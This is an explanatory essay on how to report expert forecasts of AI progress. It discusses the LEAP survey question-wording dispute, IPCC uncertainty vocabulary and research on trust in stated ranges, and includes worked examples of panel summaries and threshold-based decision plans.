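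Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election. A candidate expected to get 55 percent of the vote may have a 70 or a 90 percent chance of winning, and the vote share alone doesn't show which. Bouchard also gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to 0 or 100 percent, however likely an eruption is today.

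The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far an expert's probability of rapid progress can be from the share of panelists they expect to choose it. In a slightly simplified version of the example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. That is the best answer under LEAP's scoring, which penalises squared errors. Under the same scoring, an expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23 percent would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If the scoring penalised absolute errors instead, the first expert's best answer would be 20 percent.

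Few panelists probably did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Some people may have given their own probability of rapid progress, while others forecast the vote.

The institute's researchers asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but anyone can count votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what others will say. He also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. But as titotal replied, only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and the announcement of the report cited this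 question twice.

By 2 December the institute had changed the sentence to "the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress was rapid. The correction made the sentence true, but it could not show what the experts themselves believed about AI. titotal suggested that future surveys first ask for each person's own probability, and then for a scoreable forecast of the panel's votes.

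In their study of AI's economic effects, Karger and colleagues did ask for the probability that a scenario would be the one experts chose most often. This is closer to what readers want to know, although it still depends on how well the experts judge. The institute's summary mostly describes the economists' 14% correctly, as the chance that the rapid scenario will be the closest match, but in one place calls it the chance of the scenario "materializing". The rapid scenario could be the closest of the three descriptions without everything in it coming true, including AI-written novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and robots that fix plumbing.

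### "Bullish" superforecasters

In February 2026, the institute published the results of LEAP's fifth wave, with a short summary on its blog. In the summary, it called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress" because their median date for AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench was 2028, earlier than the other groups' dates. Good Judgment objected that "bullish" was the wrong word and that the institute had left an important passage from the full report out of the summary.

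In that passage, forecasters disagreed about what beating the score would mean. Many thought AI did well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, but struggled with geopolitics. Others noted that the human score dated from 2024, while developers could keep entering new AI systems until one passed it, perhaps by luck. So a superforecaster could expect AI to beat the score early because the test was easy to beat, and still think little of AI's judgment.

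The complaint about "bullish" is fair, since an early date on one test doesn't show optimism about automated forecasting in general. The complaint about the omission is weaker, because the blog's first sentence on the subject said that "the significance of that achievement is debated", though it gave none of the reasons. The dates in the summary were also correct. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in how people compare them with AI.

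The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. It cautioned that the results were more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead, and that they could change as more questions resolved. It also planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that the new human scores would start going out of date too.

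### What a summary should include

The LEAP dispute would have been easier to avoid if the exact question had appeared next to the 23%. A report should also give the answer format. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percent. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

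Readers also need to see the answer options and any background the experts received. Bouchard argued that even LEAP's "slow" scenario involved a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and could have raised everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario. People who disagree this much about the lowest option can't mean the same thing when they choose it. In the economic study, respondents saw an earlier panel's average answers before giving their own, which may have drawn them towards those figures.

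Counts should come before percentages, because the percentages depend on who is in the denominator.

A chart should show how individual answers are distributed. For surveys with many respondents, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends shading the range that contains the middle half of the experts. On a small panel, this shading can hide a split. If five people say 20% and five say 90%, the shaded band runs from 20% to 90% with a midpoint of 55%, and evenly spread answers could produce a similar band. Plotting one dot per expert would show the two clusters.

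A summary should report the typical expert's own range separately from the range of the experts' central estimates, because "experts are uncertain" could refer to either. For example, it might report that most experts' own ranges for the best ECI score in January 2029 were about 20 points wide, while their central estimates ran from 200 to 235. A reader could then see that the central estimates are spread over a wider range than most experts gave for their own forecasts.

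A report should also say who the "experts" are. When LEAP used the economic study's scenarios in February 2026, people in AI industry and policy gave the rapid scenario a median of 23%, economists 20% and computer scientists 15%. But the middle half of answers in each group ranged from about 10% to between 25% and 30%, so profession was a weak predictor of a person's answer. Breaking results down by group is most useful when it reveals a conflict of interest or shows that one group produced the overall result.

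The dates when people answered matter more than the publication date. The economic study stayed open for more than four months, during which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so two economists could have answered the same question after seeing different generations of AI. Organisers can record when each answer came in and compare answers from before and after a major release.

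A summary should name, for each side, a result that would count against it and the date when that result will be known. Otherwise both sides can claim to have been right, as they did over "transitory" inflation.

### Likelihood and confidence at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a standard vocabulary for reporting uncertain findings. It uses one scale for how likely something is and another for how far to trust the finding. The main likelihood terms are these:

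| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose, so anything "very likely" is also "likely".

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, with no percentages attached. The team writing a chapter chooses a level after judging how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how much it agrees (low, medium or high). Authors normally use a likelihood term only when their confidence is high or very high, unless they state otherwise.

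The two scales can distinguish panels with the same average. If ten experts have studied strong evidence and all put fast growth at 55%, the result could be "about as likely as not, high confidence". If five say 90% and five say 20%, the average is also 55%, but the low agreement means low confidence. A team following the IPCC's style would probably leave out the likelihood term and write something like "There is low confidence in any single estimate of whether fast growth will last (limited evidence, low agreement). Half the panel considers it very likely and half considers it unlikely."

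The reasons in brackets are important because "low confidence" alone could mean either that experts disagree or that they agree but have little evidence. IPCC authors set confidence levels by weighing the evidence together, not by counting votes, so organisers who borrow the scale for a panel have to judge the evidence themselves and should say that they did.

Readers vary a lot in what they take words such as "likely" to mean, so the numbers should appear beside the terms.

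### Do readers trust uncertain numbers less?

Organisers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people dismiss the result. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, in which a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and less than a vague warning did.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure. A second group saw the figure and a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed. A third group saw the figure and a statement that there was some uncertainty and "it could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average ratings. Higher numbers mean more perceived uncertainty or more trust.

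| Rating | Figure only | With a range | With a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the people who wrote the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The drop in trust from 4.52 to 4.31 could have been due to chance. When the researchers combined four experiments, they found that a range did lower trust in the figure, but by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal warning. A range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

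These results also held for a contested subject. In an experiment on migration to the UK, people who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less to begin with, but stating the uncertainty affected them in the same way as everyone else. The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw the same figure with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the other readers did.

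But people may not take in how wide a range is. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. Readers who see METR's 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 may need to be told that the lower end would mean little more than half the speed-up of the central estimate.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, first repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of COVID-19 patients in their seventies who needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% to the figure of 17% slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source. A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, tested projections of future deaths, which people might have treated differently because they know the future is uncertain. A range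 had just as little effect on trust in these projections, and verbal warnings again reduced trust more. But Kerr and colleagues also cite another study of COVID-19 forecasts in which a range did reduce trust in scientists.

The verbal warnings didn't indicate how large the uncertainty was, so readers may have objected to the missing information more than to the use of words. A summary that gives exact counts in words might do as well as one with a numerical range, though neither study tested this.

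Both studies used a single source reporting its own uncertainty. A split panel is a harder case, because readers learn that the experts contradict each other. In experiments published in 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson compared pairs of sources that agreed on a vague message with pairs that gave precise but conflicting messages, keeping the overall information about the same. People generally preferred the vague sources and found the conflicting ones less credible. By analogy, readers may trust two experts who both say "between 20% and 90%" more than a pair in which one says 20% and the other says 90%.

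Organisers therefore have a reason to present a disagreement as a shared range, but doing so would mislead readers. It would imply that every expert considers the middle values plausible, when nobody in the two-camp panel does. Giving each side's reasons is more honest and shows readers that competent experts can disagree.

### Three summaries of the same panel

The invented panel of 40 had 14 people who said the speed-up was a lasting trend, 9 who said it was short-run variation, 13 who were uncertain and 4 who never replied. One newspaper might write:

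> Six in ten experts say the AI speed-up is here to stay.

This counts only the 23 people who chose a side. Another newspaper could use the same data to write:

> Nearly two thirds of experts do not expect the AI speed-up to last.

Of the 40 experts, 26 did not answer "lasting", but only nine of those 26 said the speed-up would fade. Reporting that the 26 "do not expect it to last" would mislead most readers, who would take the phrase to mean "expect it to end".

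For an example of a sound report, suppose also that ten of the 40 respondents work at AI companies, and that seven of those ten said "lasting", one said "short-run" and two were uncertain.

AI specialists are divided over whether the recent speed-up will last. Organisers asked 40 people, "Is the recent speed-up in AI progress a lasting trend or short-run variation?" Fourteen said lasting, nine said short-run, 13 were uncertain and four did not reply. Of the 13, four thought the evidence was balanced, four knew too little to judge, two leaned towards lasting, one leaned towards short-run and two gave no estimate. Half of those who said lasting work at AI companies. Among people who work elsewhere, seven said lasting and eight said short-run. The organisers chose whom to invite, so the counts do not represent all AI researchers. The answers arrived between 10 and 14 November 2026, after METR's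 report on Anthropic and the release of Claude Fable 5.2. The question set no time limit, but the organisers will count a best ECI score of 219 or more on 1 January 2029 as evidence for a lasting trend, and a lower score as evidence against one.

A one-sentence report could read, "Of 40 AI specialists, 14 expect the speed-up to last, nine expect it to fade, and the rest are undecided or did not reply." This is barely longer than the misleading versions. An editor with room for a second sentence should add the finding about company employees, because the lead of "lasting" depends on their answers.

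### Acting on a split

A decision-maker doesn't have to wait for experts to agree. One option is to decide now what to do at each rate of progress that might be observed later. With the specimen questionnaire's thresholds for July 2027, an organisation's plan could look like this:

| Best ECI score on 1 July 2027 | Average gain since 9 November 2026 | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Under about 9 points a year | Do nothing, and check again in January 2028 |
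| 180 to below 188 | About 9 to 22 points a year | Get quotes and approve a budget, but don't spend it |
| 188 or more | About 22 points a year or more | Start the full preparations |

Whether such a plan is better than acting at once depends on the cost of delay. In the earlier example, preparations cost $3 million and save $10 million if fast growth lasts. Suppose that saving falls to $8 million if the organisation waits until July to start. Suppose also that the July score has a 90% chance of reaching at least 188 if fast growth will last and a 30% chance if it won't, since a temporary speed-up can also produce a high score. The next table gives the average net gain, in millions of dollars, according to each camp on the two-camp panel. For simplicity, it ignores the small cost of getting quotes and the possibility of starting after July.

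| Plan | If the chance of lasting fast growth is 90% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Prepare in July 2027 if the score is at least 188 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Never prepare | 0 | 0 |

For the second figure in the middle row, fast growth lasts and the July score is high in 18% of cases, which saves an average of $1.44 million across all cases. The score is high in 42% of all cases, so the average cost is $1.26 million.

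Waiting for the July score is the only plan that both camps expect to make money. The optimists would still rather start now, because they think the delay costs $2 million on average. In this example, waiting is the best plan for anyone who puts the chance of lasting fast growth between about 17% and 46%. Above that range it is better to prepare now, and below it to do nothing. If preparing took so long that a July start would be useless, the organisation would have to decide today whether to prepare.

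The organisation should write the plan down before the score comes out, because a disappointing or exciting result could tempt it to reinterpret the threshold. Measurement error could put a score just above or below 188, so an organisation facing a large expense might ask for a second model, preferably from another company, to confirm the result. The organisation should also choose a substitute measure now in case Epoch AI stops publishing the index or the benchmarks become too easy to measure further progress.
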